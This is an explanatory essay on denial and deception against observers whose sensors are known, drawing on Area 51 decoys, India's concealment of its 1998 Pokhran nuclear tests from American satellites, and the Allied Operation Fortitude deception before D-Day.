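# Deception and Denial Against an Observer Whose Sensors Are Known

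## What does it mean to deceive an observer whose sensors are known?

In the early 1960s, crews tested the A-12, a secret American spy plane, at the Nevada base known as Area 51. Each morning they received a list of the Soviet satellites due overhead, and they pushed the aircraft into sheds before each pass. But a plane's shadow cools the desert floor, and an infrared satellite could detect the cool outline after the plane had gone. So the crews also set out cardboard planes in fanciful shapes to leave false outlines, and sometimes ran heaters beside imaginary engines, according to veterans' recollections reported in *Revealed* (Handwerk, 2011).

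The sheds are an example of denial, which means keeping true information from an observer by hiding it, staying silent or blocking the observer's means of collecting it. The cardboard planes are an example of deception, which means giving an observer false or selected true information so that it reaches a wrong judgement.

A smaller example shows why people use the two together. Suppose an army owns one tank and its enemy knows this. If the army drives the tank into a barn, the enemy's aircraft photograph no tank, but the enemy knows one is missing and keeps searching. If the army leaves the tank in the open and inflates a rubber one ten miles away, the enemy counts two and knows one must be fake. If the army does both, the enemy counts one tank, as it expected, but in the wrong place, and the count gives it no reason to suspect the decoy or search the barn.

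The decoy could be genuine. If the army lets the enemy photograph the real tank in a repair yard on Monday and drives it away unseen that night, the enemy has an authentic photograph but wrongly concludes that the tank is out of action. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) covers such cases by including "true but tailored" information in its definition of deception. Bruce, a former CIA officer, also studied eight major intelligence failures, including the one over India's nuclear tests, and found that denial contributed to all eight and deception to six. Bruce chose cases in which intelligence failed, so the count doesn't show how often observers see through such efforts.

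Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, define deception more broadly, as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality for competitive advantage. They include secrecy, since every deceiver has some truth to protect. Keeping the narrower usage is practical because an observer can lose evidence without coming to believe anything false, and it helps to have a separate word for that. Their definition does bring out the victim's role, since someone whose false story nobody believes has lied but has not deceived. A deceiver wants to influence the target's beliefs, and through them the target's actions, and to profit from those actions. A belief that changes no decision gains the deceiver nothing, though historians often call a deception successful once the target believes it.

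Western study of the subject grew out of the Second World War and the Cold War. The earliest American study that Bruce could trace dates from 1946, when the Office of Naval Intelligence assessed whether the Soviet Union could deceive the United States. Interest rose in the 1970s because Britain and the United States began to declassify their wartime deception files, and because American agencies had to check whether the Soviet Union, which practised maskirovka (a combination of concealment, decoys, disinformation and secrecy), was complying with arms control treaties. The CIA funded work by Daniel and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School. In 1982 it set up its first analytic unit for foreign deception, which it disbanded a few years later. The account of the discipline's decline comes from Bruce, who served in that unit and advocates rebuilding it. The war in Ukraine has since brought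 new attention to the subject. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) lists a "signature battle" among the trends now driving military deception.

### Sensors, channels, signatures and recognition keys

A sensor is any means by which an observer collects evidence, including satellites, radio interception, seismometers, inspectors and spies. A channel is one route by which evidence reaches the observer, such as imagery or agents' reports. Many sensors can share a channel. If twenty spies report through one radio operator, whoever controls the operator controls what the observer receives from all twenty, so agreement among the reports is weak evidence that they are true.

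A signature is the pattern of detectable traces that an activity leaves. A military headquarters has vehicles and shelters that a camera can record, and it emits radio signals that a receiver can pick up. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* treats these as a physical and a technical signature, and describes decoys that imitate the physical one and transmissions that imitate the technical one. A decoy headquarters without radio traffic would fool a camera but make anyone who was also listening suspicious.

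Analysts usually look for recognition keys, the particular signs that identify an activity, rather than work through its whole signature. *The 5 Ss*, a training text for analysts of aerial photographs, lists five basic factors: size, shape, shadow, shade and surroundings. Image-recognition software also depends on keys, even when no programmer has written them down.

A deceiver can spoil a key much more easily than a whole signature. In 2023 Russian crews began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. A person looking at the photographs still sees a bomber. The tyres leave most of the signature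 in place but disturb the key, which is the outline and surface the software relies on.

### Five things a deceiver may know

To call a sensor "known" can mean several things. The five kinds of knowledge below stand in rising order of use to a deceiver.

1. *That a sensor exists.* A deceiver that knows only this has to hide everything all the time, under roofs or underground, and has to move its messages from radio to couriers and landlines. Spies often supply the knowledge. In 1982 and 1983 analysts from three American agencies reviewed espionage cases that had exposed American intelligence satellites to the Soviet Union, Bruce recounts, and the justification for new secret collection programmes was that Soviet officials already understood the existing ones well.

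2. *When and where it looks.* Many satellites pass overhead at predictable times, so a deceiver can work in the open between passes. This costs less than permanent concealment, though it still costs something. In a television documentary that Handwerk quotes, a former procurement manager at Area 51 says that having to run an aircraft in and out of its hangar again and again made the work very difficult.

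3. *Which signs it looks for.* The morning list at Area 51 also gave the type of each satellite. A crew that knows an infrared instrument is coming knows that ground temperature matters, which an ordinary camera would not record. With this knowledge a deceiver can leave much of an activity exposed and remove, or counterfeit, only the recognition keys. The Area 51 crews took the cardboard planes indoors before each pass, because they wanted the satellite to record only the heat pattern.

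4. *How the observer turns signs into a judgement.* Analysts combine signs by rules, written or habitual. Daniel and colleagues give the example of a newspaper report that places a general elsewhere, thin radio traffic, and a photograph of ships unloading cargo. Each is a minor item, and together they lead an analyst to conclude that no landing from the sea is near. A planner at Allied headquarters wrote in 1944 that an enemy reacts only to information that a second source confirms. A deceiver who knows that rule provides the second source. Knowledge of the observer's expectations belongs here as well, since people tend to ignore or explain away evidence against what they firmly believe.

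5. *What the observer believes now.* Feedback is what the deceiver learns about what the observer has seen and believes. It tells the deceiver which parts of a false story have arrived, which need support, and when to stop because the story has worn thin. The best feedback comes from broken codes and from spies, because the observer does not know that it is giving anything away.

The last element is feedback, without which the deceiver can't tell whether the deception is working. Daniel and colleagues point out that a false sign may arrive garbled or not at all, and that the observer may misread or dismiss it. Feedback is also a risk, because an observer that discovers its reactions are leaking can send false ones through the same channel and deceive the deceiver.

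The crews at Area 51 had some feedback, because American spies had learned that the Soviets had a drawing of the plane. This led the crews to suspect the infrared satellites and build the decoys. Handwerk doesn't report what Soviet analysts made of the cardboard shapes, so the account shows that the crews attempted a deception but not whether it fooled anyone.

An observer that publishes its sensors, schedule, recognition keys and rules of judgement gives a deceiver the first four kinds of knowledge on the list. It can still keep its current beliefs secret, unless it acts on them where the deceiver can watch.

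### Confusing an observer and convincing it

Daniel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deception by their effect on the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception, which they call A-type, adds plausible alternatives until the target does not know what to believe. Misleading deception, or M-type, reduces ambiguity by making one wrong alternative attractive.

A deception that convinces a defender of something false can help an attacker more than one that leaves the defender unsure. Suppose a defender has ten divisions and five beaches where an enemy might land. If a deception makes all five beaches look equally likely, the defender puts two divisions on each, and the attacker meets two wherever it lands. If a deception convinces the defender that the landing will come at one beach, the defender puts all ten divisions there, and the attacker meets none by landing at another.

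Daniel and colleagues judge that strategic deceivers most often try to mislead, and the larger reward helps explain why. Daniel and colleagues expect complete success to be rare, since prudent commanders keep something in reserve for other possibilities. A defender that sends six divisions to the wrong beach and leaves one on each of the others has resisted part of the deception, but the attacker still faces only one division where it might have faced two. They therefore treat outcomes as a range from utter confusion to confident error. They place Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944, about three quarters of the way towards confident error, though this is a historian's estimate. A deception that shifts along the range while it is running usually moves from misleading the target to merely confusing it, because the target puts off the choice that the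 deceiver wants it to make.

Confusion is the easier effect to produce because the false alternatives need only be plausible and threatening enough that the target cannot ignore them. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) retains the category. A passage from it quoted by the Federation of American Scientists lists the expected effects as delayed decisions, paralysis, and forces sent far from where they are needed. The drawback of confusion is that a confused observer usually knows it is confused and keeps collecting evidence, which a convinced observer has much less reason to do.

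### Blinded, uncertain or misled

The observer faces three possible outcomes. It is blinded when the evidence it needs does not reach it, left uncertain when the evidence it receives fits several explanations, and misled when it becomes confident of something false.

These outcomes correspond only roughly to methods. Denial tends to blind the observer, ambiguity-increasing deception to leave it uncertain, and misleading deception to mislead it, but the outcome also depends on what the observer assumes. Suppose an observer thinks a site is equally likely to be active or idle, and its satellite would notice an active site nine times in ten if nobody were hiding anything. If the satellite finds nothing, an observer that ignores the possibility of concealment will put the chance of activity at about 9 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.55). But if the site is in fact active under a perfect roof, the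 pictures would have been empty whether it was active or idle, and the right figure is still 50 per cent. Denial has misled this observer without a decoy or a false report, because the observer took an empty picture as evidence of an idle site. Another observer with the same pictures that allowed properly for roofs would know it was blinded and could send an inspector.

The three outcomes also differ in how much they harm a deceiver who fails. Daniel and colleagues argue that if the target ignores or dismisses the false signals, the deceiver is probably no worse off than before. That seems right for a war in which the enemy already expects an attack and is only guessing where it will come. It is much less convincing when someone is hiding a forbidden activity from an observer that suspects nothing, because a decoy recognised as fake may be the observer's first sign that there is anything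 to find.

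## How did India prepare its 1998 nuclear tests under American satellites?

India had to hide its 1998 nuclear tests from American analysts who already knew where to look. It had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 at Pokhran, a military range in the Rajasthan desert, and in late 1995 satellite photographs of the range showed the analysts signs that India was preparing a second test. The United States protested and India held back. On 11 May 1998 Indian scientists exploded three devices there, with no warning from American agencies, and on 13 May they exploded two more.

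### 1974: a surprise that needed little deception

Inattention was enough for India's 1974 nuclear test to surprise the United States. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) includes the post-mortem that American intelligence staff wrote two months after the test. Policymakers had given India's nuclear programme a low priority, and reporting on it declined in the twenty months before the explosion. Analysts may also have assumed that finding hard evidence was someone else's job. Some had requested satellite photographs but never asked the government's interpretation centre to examine them. Censors removed the post-mortem's discussion of those photographs, so the public does not know what they showed.

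In January 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that an Indian attempt to conceal preparations for a nuclear test "may well succeed" because the United States was making only a modest effort to collect evidence. That June a Japanese diplomat told American officials that India had decided to conduct a test in the Thar Desert. Officials discounted the report because it was not the official view of the Japanese foreign ministry.

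### The photograph of 1995

By 1995 the Americans were watching closely. Emails among arms control staff, published in Burr (2013), show that they tracked the cables that carry measurements out of a test shaft, a pile of earth for covering the device once it was in the hole, and trucks and people at a drilling site. These recognition keys were hard to interpret, and one email called the evidence "clear as mud". At one point the cables looked different, but the staff suspected that the satellite had only photographed them from another angle.

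In mid-December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph of the site to A. N. Varma, principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, and warned that a test would backfire. The New York Times published the story on 15 December, and President Clinton telephoned Rao. No test followed. By January the State Department's analysts thought Rao had probably let the scientists prepare without authorising a test. They could see the preparations in the photographs but could not tell from them whether Rao had made a decision.

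The protest taught India which signs the analysts looked for, and confirmed that they had noticed the preparations. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, writes that the photograph showed the movement of vehicles and test equipment, and that it gave Indian officials an excellent understanding of the signs analysts relied on. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who led the official inquiry into the 1998 failure, put the damage lower, saying at a press conference transcribed by the CIA (1998) that the United States "probably did suffer a little bit". Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a briefing for Congress, says only that the protest may have given India some insight.

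*Feint and jab* (Krishnan and Jose, 1998) reports that Indian and American officials also credited India's own imaging satellites with teaching Indians what a camera in space can and cannot record. American surveillance also had gaps before 1998. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) recounts that in May 1996 a government led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) held office for less than two weeks, and an Indian team lowered at least one nuclear device into a shaft. American intelligence noticed more activity at the range but missed the device.

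Jeremiah thought the protest had probably averted tests in 1995 and 1996, and argued that intelligence has value only when a government uses it. The protest gained the United States more than two years' delay but disclosed some of the keys its analysts used to recognize test preparations. The United States then made the mistake of continuing to rely on those keys.

### When the satellites came over

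A satellite in low orbit coasts around the Earth fourteen or fifteen times a day while the Earth turns beneath it. Anyone who has measured its orbit can therefore calculate when it will next pass over a given place. Its operators can change the orbit by firing an engine, but they rarely do because fuel is limited, so a satellite cannot easily arrive at a random hour as an inspector on the ground can.

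If three satellites each make three usable eight-minute passes over a site every day, they watch it for 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 minutes. That is 5 per cent of the day's 1,440 minutes, so people can work in the open for the other 95 per cent.

A week after the tests, Allen Thomson calculated the actual satellite coverage from orbital data that anyone could find on the web. Hobbyists had tracked American spy satellites for decades using little more than stopwatches and binoculars. *India evaded sypsats?* (Thomson, 1998) lists every pass over Pokhran from 6 to 11 May by three satellites with optical and infrared cameras and two with imaging radar. On 7 May, the camera satellites made five daylight passes totalling about 67 minutes, close to the 5 per cent in the example. With night passes and the radar satellites included, the total was about three hours, or an eighth of the day. Even with all five satellites,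 there were gaps of three to almost eight hours, usually two a day. Thomson could not rule out that other satellites with unpublished orbits were covering those gaps.

The explosions of 11 May fell in the middle of such a gap, nearly two hours after a camera satellite had passed and two and a half hours before a radar satellite arrived. The weather determined this timing. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001), which draws partly on a book by the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa, says that the team planned to fire at about 9 a.m. but waited until 3:45 p.m. because the wind was blowing towards inhabited areas. According to Thomson's table, an explosion at 9 a.m. would have come within about an hour of the next camera pass.

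Diamond's *India able to evade satellites* reports that Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that India had picked May, a season of sandstorms, to blind the cameras. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives more ordinary reasons for the date. The scientists needed thirty days from the decision in April. India's president, who did not know of the plan, was due to be abroad until 10 May, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission could not miss a daughter's wedding on 27 April without arousing suspicion. These constraints made 11 May the earliest practical date. The sandstorms may have helped, but India need not have chosen the date because of them.

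The engineers certainly could have fit their daily work between satellite passes, and it is plausible that they did, but the evidence is weak and comes mostly from people outside the operation. Diamond's source is R. R. Subramanian, a physicist at an independent institute in New Delhi, and The Independent attributed the claim to unnamed analysts. Fair repeats it as fact in a scholarly article. U. R. Rao, a member of India's Space Commission, told The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998) that anyone could compute the passes, but he described the essential precautions as secrecy and as little activity at the site as possible.

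### Keeping the range unremarkable

The measures at the site have better support. Jeremiah confirmed in general terms that the Indians "took pains to avoid" the characteristics they had learned were useful to the United States. The details come from Indian accounts and the press, which describe the work of the army's 58 Engineer Regiment. Its commander, Colonel Gopal Kaushik, had drawn lessons from 1995.

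According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the regiment did much of its work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking place before dawn, so that an analyst comparing photographs from successive days would conclude that nothing had moved. Darkness hides work only from ordinary cameras, and Thomson's table shows infrared and radar satellites overhead at night as well, so returning the equipment probably mattered more than working in the dark. It was also deception, not only denial, because it gave the analyst false evidence that the site was idle.

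The soldiers shaped piles of sand to look like wind-blown dunes. They buried the cables, which had helped give away the test preparations in 1995, and replanted desert vegetation over them. They also hung netting over the shafts, as a photograph shows. The Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that the netting could have backfired. If the shaft in the photograph was an old one that had stood uncovered for almost two decades, suddenly covering it might have revealed that something was happening there.

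The Indian defence magazine Force reports a 2008 television interview with K. Santhanam, who directed the site preparations. He said that the army had dug the two deep shafts in 1981 and 1982, and that the small devices went into abandoned dry wells. If his account is accurate, India avoided one of the largest signatures of test preparation, because there was no new deep excavation for the Americans to find in 1998.

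India also gave the test shafts code names such as White House and Taj Mahal, so that anyone intercepting its radio traffic would hear nothing about a nuclear test. The names appear in the Nuclear Weapon Archive and in Clark, who cites a press article in DailyO for them. None of these three sources reports what American listeners intercepted.

The scientists wore army combat dress so that they would look like the soldiers who maintained the range in satellite photographs. Aviation & Defence Universe's *SHAKTI 98*, an Indian account with details from the site, adds that they kept their sports shoes because they could not get used to army boots, and that A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, one of the two leading scientists, hid his long hair under a hat. DailyO reproduces a photograph of the two leaders in fatigues. Clark writes that the scientists also travelled in small groups under false names, pretending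 to attend conferences, but cites no source.

### Closing the human channel

Very few people knew about the tests in advance. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says that even the defence minister did not know. On the American side, Jeremiah also said that apparently only a limited number of senior people had known. Such secrecy protects against spies, but officials told the New York Times that the CIA had failed to recruit anyone with information on India's nuclear intentions, according to Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998). Secrecy also allows a minister who knows nothing of a test to deny it sincerely.

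American officials are the main source for the false assurances. At the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1998) of 14 May, spokesman James Rubin counted twenty high-level contacts in recent weeks and months and accused India of "a campaign of duplicity". When reporters asked for documents, Rubin gave only a general account of what American officials had heard. American officials told Fair in 1999 interviews that the new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the BJP, had assured visiting American envoy Bill Richardson in April 1998 that India would first carry out a strategic review and that there was no need to worry.

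The review was real. According to Fair's dates, Vajpayee appointed a task force to begin it on 10 April, two days after deciding to test. Observers were reassured because they knew that such reviews could take years in India. The assurance was true, but it was tailored to what the Americans already expected, which was that a party would moderate its campaign positions once in office.

The best-known trick of 1998 has the least evidence behind it. Krishnan and Jose report that for a month Indian crews unloaded heavy equipment at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast, to make preparations for the small Trishul missile look like those for the much larger Agni. American analysts supposedly turned their satellites towards Chandipur while the engineers finished their work at Pokhran. Krishnan and Jose name no source, and Clark tells the same story from press reports of May 1998. When a reporter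 asked Jeremiah about it, he replied, "I wouldn't give too much credence to that report."

Jeremiah had seen the classified record, though an American official would also have had a motive to play down a successful trick. Fair's interviews suggest that the Americans may have been watching the missile ranges without being lured there. Several officials said that Indian missiles already worried them more than a nuclear test did, because they believed they had dissuaded India from testing.

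### Deception or inattention?

Press reports soon contradicted an unnamed official's early claim, quoted in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998), that "our overhead saw and heard nothing." According to CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, The Washington Post reported that a satellite had recorded clear evidence of preparations at about midnight in Washington, six hours before the blasts, when no analyst responsible for India's nuclear programme was on duty. A later Post report, summarised by Rediff, said that a satellite had photographed bulldozers near the site on 8 May. It also said that an analyst had noticed the removal of fences shortly after 3 a.m. on the 11th, and that experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive.

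The reports disagree about who was at work that night, but in both of them the evidence existed before the explosions. Thomson's table is consistent with this, since it puts a camera satellite over Pokhran shortly after midnight Washington time. In India that was after nine in the morning, the planned time of firing. The wind delayed the tests, which gave the Americans a last chance to see the preparations. Without the delay, the satellite would have photographed the aftermath.

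Earlier evidence was much more ambiguous. Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on the old pictures for about five days, and they could find signs that something might be going on. In the spring of 1998, one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. Jeremiah added that similar activity had gone on at the range throughout the 1990s, so it was hard to tell how unusual the last few days were. His ten analysts also had the advantage of knowing that India had carried out the tests.

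Constant activity is good cover because it makes seeing activity at the range weak evidence of a test. Suppose, for illustration, that bulldozers appear there in eight weeks out of ten when no test is coming and in nine out of ten when one is. An analyst who puts the chance of a test at 5 per cent and then sees bulldozers should raise it only to about 5.6 per cent. A few more analysts would have made little difference. A cable or a row of scientists in civilian clothes might have raised the estimate more, and the engineers worked to remove such evidence.

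When asked how much of the surprise was an intelligence failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal". Burr puts more weight on the American failure, writing that satellite imagery could have provided early warning but nobody analysed it in time, though Burr also credits India with far better concealment than in 1995. Jeremiah said the agencies collected far more than they examined, with "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor", but he was speaking about American intelligence in general. His remark does not establish that a decisive picture of Pokhran went unexamined for weeks.

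Concealment probably explains more of the surprise from the decision in early April until about 8 May, because the pictures that analysts did examine looked routine. Over the last three days, and especially the last six hours, inattention was probably the larger cause. India's 1974 test supports giving inattention a large role, since it was also a surprise and the declassified documents describe no elaborate deception before it.

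The two causes were connected. A CIA paper of 13 April 1998 suggested that no change in India's nuclear policy was imminent, although the BJP had campaigned on a promise to "induct" nuclear weapons. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, thinks the success of 1995 may have helped persuade analysts that India would not test. Jeremiah blamed an assumption, shared by policymakers and analysts, that Indian leaders would weigh the economic costs as Americans would. The assurances reinforced that belief, so by then the United States was misled, in the sense used here, as well as blinded. People who held the belief saw little reason to assign more analysts to Pokhran or to keep one watching it on a Sunday night.

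Even if analysts had read the last pictures perfectly, their warning would have come too late for diplomacy on the scale of 1995, when Wisner and Clinton had days to act. A warning on 8 May might have allowed another protest. Asked whether better intelligence could have averted the 1998 tests, Jeremiah gave his personal opinion: "no. I don't think you were to going to turn them around."

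## How did the Allies make Germany see an army that did not exist?

The Allies could not hide their preparations to invade France in 1944 the way India later hid its test preparations, because hundreds of thousands of troops were gathering in England. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) quotes a German account that called the coming attack an open secret by 1943. The Germans did not know when or where it would come, but most of their commanders expected it at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest and the route to Germany shortest. The Allies chose Normandy and used Operation Fortitude to keep Germany's attention on Calais.

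The deception had to last several weeks beyond the landing, because the Allies had to bring everything by ship and could not build up forces as fast as Germany could. Allied planners calculated that if Germany recognised Normandy as the main attack and marched at once, it could assemble 31 divisions there within a month, nine of them armoured, according to a Military History Quarterly article on HistoryNet.

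### Two false invasions

Fortitude had a northern and a southern part. In the north, the Allies invented a British Fourth Army in Scotland that would supposedly attack Norway with 250,000 men in eight divisions (Bacon, *Second World War Deception*, 1998). Some of its divisions were real. The Allies wanted to keep the German garrison in Norway from moving to France.

The Allies invented the First United States Army Group, or FUSAG, and placed it in south-east England under General George Patton, whom the Germans thought the best Allied commander. Until the Normandy landing on 6 June, the story was that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais in late July. The Allies then changed the story to present Normandy as a diversion, with Patton due to cross to Calais once German reserves had left to fight there. The landing could not disprove this second story, because a diversion could also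 have involved a large attack in Normandy without Patton.

FUSAG was partly real. The HistoryNet article lists both real and imaginary formations in it, although MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes it as eleven non-existent divisions. English Heritage's *D-Day Deception* places most of the First Canadian Army in south-east England early in 1944, so a German who managed to check that part of the story would have found it true.

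The Allies also benefited from an earlier deception that had failed. In 1943 they staged Operation Cockade, a set of fake attacks on France and Norway. The Germans hardly reacted, and even moved ten divisions out of France during the operation. But Bacon notes that Cockade left them believing there were 51 Allied divisions in Britain when there were only 17. The planners of 1944 could add to a false count that Germany already accepted.

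### The spies in Britain

Germany relied most on its spies in Britain, and the British controlled them. One of the first, a Welsh electrical engineer named Arthur Owens, offered his services to MI5, Britain's security service, before the war. German intelligence gave him a radio and told new spies arriving in Britain to contact him, and he handed them over to MI5. Tavares recounts that of 21 agents Germany sent ahead of its planned invasion of Britain, 20 surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself.

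MI5 turned the useful spies into double agents, who pretended to work for Germany while working for Britain. A committee of officials decided what true and false information the agents could send. It was called the Twenty Committee because the Roman numeral XX is a double cross. Andrew's *MI5 in World War II* quotes the committee's chairman, J. C. Masterman: "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

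The British did not at first realise that they had found every German agent in Britain (Maxmin, 2016, *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude*). In February 1944 the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, still feared an undiscovered spy and asked Churchill to move civilians away from the south coast. Churchill refused, but gave in in late March.

Because the British ran the spies, they knew how this German sensor worked and, more importantly, wrote its reports. German intelligence also sent the agents questionnaires, from which the British learned what it wanted to know and what it had already learned.

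The most trusted agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 code-named Garbo. Pujol hated Nazism and offered to spy for Britain, which turned him away several times. He then persuaded German intelligence to send him to England, went to Lisbon instead, and made up his reports from a guidebook and library books. One report claimed that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, and his German handlers did not notice the mistake. British codebreakers began to see German messages about a spy in England whose reports were full of errors. MI5 brought him to London in April 1942.

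There he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents, including a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh fascist. The network let Garbo report from many places at once, and he could blame a sub-agent when Germany caught a false report. He and Harris wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. Between January 1944 and the landings, Garbo and his German controllers in Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages.

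To earn the Germans' trust, Garbo sent them true information that arrived too late to use. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he posted a letter reporting a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter arrived too late to act on, but its postmark proved that he had known in advance. The Germans replied that his last reports were "magnificent".

Other double agents then supplied the confirmation that a careful analyst looks for. In late April 1944 Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area. A few days later Brutus, a Polish officer whom the Germans had recruited and sent to Britain, reported the same move. Both divisions were still in the west, one of them in Wales. German analysts treated the reports as independent, but the same British organisation had approved both.

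After the war, British intelligence attributed Germany's picture of the invasion armies almost entirely to Garbo, Brutus and their associates. Tavares adds that German intelligence stopped trying to send new agents to England after 1942 because it trusted the ones it already had there, who were feeding it false information.

### Radio, aircraft and neutral capitals

The Allies had to be more careful with German radio interception, because they did not control it. The British believed that German listeners could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours, so they had to place each transmitter roughly where the imaginary unit was supposed to be. In Scotland, about two dozen officers exchanged messages in an easily broken cipher, asking for crampons and ski bindings. In the south, the first FUSAG messages went out on 24 April. Signallers worked eight-hour shifts around the clock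 in tunnels beneath Dover Castle, sending coded messages whose meaning they did not know. When a real division moved to its port, it stopped transmitting, and a small team stayed behind to imitate its signals.

In the south, intercepted radio traffic added detail to what the agents had reported. In the north, much of the radio effort was probably wasted. Tavares found that the German army in Norway had sent its radio reconnaissance units to Finland to listen to the Soviets. The Allies knew that these units existed and how well they worked, but had misjudged where they were listening. The agents could still convey the northern story without the radio traffic.

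German air reconnaissance mattered least, because Allied fighters kept most of it away. An official despatch in The Gazette calls this effort "highly successful" during the weeks when the invasion force was assembling. Planners decided that elaborate visual tricks were unnecessary in Scotland. In the south-east, they floated dummy landing craft made of scaffolding, canvas and empty barrels, and film-set builders put up a false oil dock at Dover. But keeping aircraft away probably contributed more than the dummies did, because it denied Germany photographs that could have shown where the real army was and contradicted its spies' reports.

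Even on 6 June, German patrols flew mainly over the Pas de Calais and made only about 50 sorties over the landing beaches and their approaches, according to *The Assault*, part of Eisenhower's report on the campaign.

German troops in France could also see which places the Allies were attacking. The Allies had no easy way to fake this evidence, so they flew real bombing and reconnaissance missions, and sent more of them to the Pas de Calais than to Normandy.

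Diplomatic gossip was the hardest channel to control. In Operation Graffham the Allies asked neutral Sweden for the right to fly over its territory and for help with supplies, pressing the requests in the hope that Swedes would leak them and Germany would think an attack on Norway was likely. At the end of May they sent an actor who resembled the British commander, Field Marshal Montgomery, to Gibraltar, where they knew Spanish observers watched the airfield. They wanted Germany to conclude that the invasion was unlikely to be days away if Montgomery was abroad. It is difficult to connect either trick to a particular German decision.

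An attempt at denial in this channel did give away a clue to when the landings would come. On 17 April Churchill stopped foreign embassies in Britain from sending uninspected messages home. Early in May Hitler remarked that the English could keep up such measures for only six to eight weeks. Six to eight weeks from 17 April is 29 May to 12 June, and the landings came in the middle of that period.

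### Reading Germany's reactions

The Allies read Germany's coded messages and so learned how it had received the story. The German forces enciphered their radio traffic with a machine called Enigma, which they thought was secure. Polish mathematicians had broken it in 1932 and later passed their knowledge to Britain. The Allies called the intelligence from the decoded messages Ultra.

Tavares calls the arrangement a closed loop. The British wrote a report and sent it to Madrid over Garbo's radio. The Germans there enciphered it and sent it on to Berlin, often with an opinion of its value, and the British deciphered that message. Garbo could then disown a report the Germans doubted, and other agents could add to one they believed. When Ultra showed that Germany believed in a full British army in the north with an American corps attached, Garbo's network reported that the Fourth Army had its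 headquarters in Edinburgh, and the agents reported an American corps in Northern Ireland.

Feedback could also reveal problems too late for the deceivers to correct them. For months, British intelligence reported in its weekly summaries that Germany expected the main attack at the Pas de Calais. In the summary of 29 May, it warned that German troop movements suggested Germany saw the coast between Le Havre and Cherbourg, which includes the Normandy beaches, as a likely target and perhaps the main one. One German division had moved up to overlook Omaha Beach, and others had moved into the areas where American paratroops were to land. Eisenhower's air commander advised him to cancel the drops, but he refused.

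At the beginning of April, Hitler expected an attack in Normandy, according to *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021). So before the landings, Fortitude had left him more uncertain than misled. He thought the Allies might attack Normandy first and Calais second, and he reinforced both. This made the story the Allies told after 6 June easier to believe.

### Garbo's message of 9 June

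A few hours before the landings, the Allies let Garbo warn Germany about them. He told Madrid to listen for an urgent message at 3 a.m. on 6 June, too late for German divisions to move. MI5 reports that the German operator did not come on the air, but in Tavares's account, Madrid received the message and did not forward it until 6:08, after the bombardment had begun. Garbo complained bitterly about the negligence. His warning had been correct, and his German handlers were responsible for the delay.

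On 8 June the German high command ordered the 1st SS Panzer Division to Normandy, along with forces of the Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Pas de Calais. The source is *GARBO* (2026), Thames & Hudson's extract from a book by Mark Dunton of Britain's National Archives.

Around midnight that night Garbo sent his most important message. He said he had consulted his agents and concluded that the Normandy landings were a diversion. He reported that no FUSAG unit had taken part and that Patton's force was still in south-east England. He took the heavy bombing of the Pas de Calais as a sign that the real attack would come there, on the shortest route to Berlin. He asked his handlers to submit the report urgently to the high command.

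Much of this evidence was true, and Germany could check some of it. The Allies were bombing the Pas de Calais, and German troops in Normandy had met none of FUSAG's imaginary divisions. Germany wrongly inferred that those divisions were waiting in Kent.

Madrid sent the message on to Berlin. General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, had given him a copy by 10 p.m. on 9 June. By 7:30 the next morning Hitler had cancelled the movement orders, and the 1st SS Panzer Division halted. Google Arts & Culture reproduces the message as the Allies intercepted and deciphered it, and describes it as their evidence that the German high command had accepted the story.

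Tavares probably overstates the case by attributing the effect entirely to German trust in Garbo. His own account mentions two other reports that reached Berlin at about the same time. A German agent in Stockholm, whom Britain did not control, had concluded from talking to Swedish officers that a second landing would follow, and another agent there predicted attacks on Norway and Denmark. Hitler therefore had what looked like independent confirmation, and some of the Stockholm information really was independent of MI5, though it was still wrong.

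Germany's trust in Garbo survived the campaign. On 29 July his handlers told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

### Counting the divisions

The story of a second invasion depended on Germany's count of the Allied army. These are its estimates beside the true figures:

| Date | German estimate of Allied divisions | True figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1943 | 51 | 17 | Bacon |
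| January 1944 | 55 | 37 | Tavares |
| May 1944 | 79 | 52 | Tavares |
| 1 June 1944 | 89 | 47 | HistoryNet |

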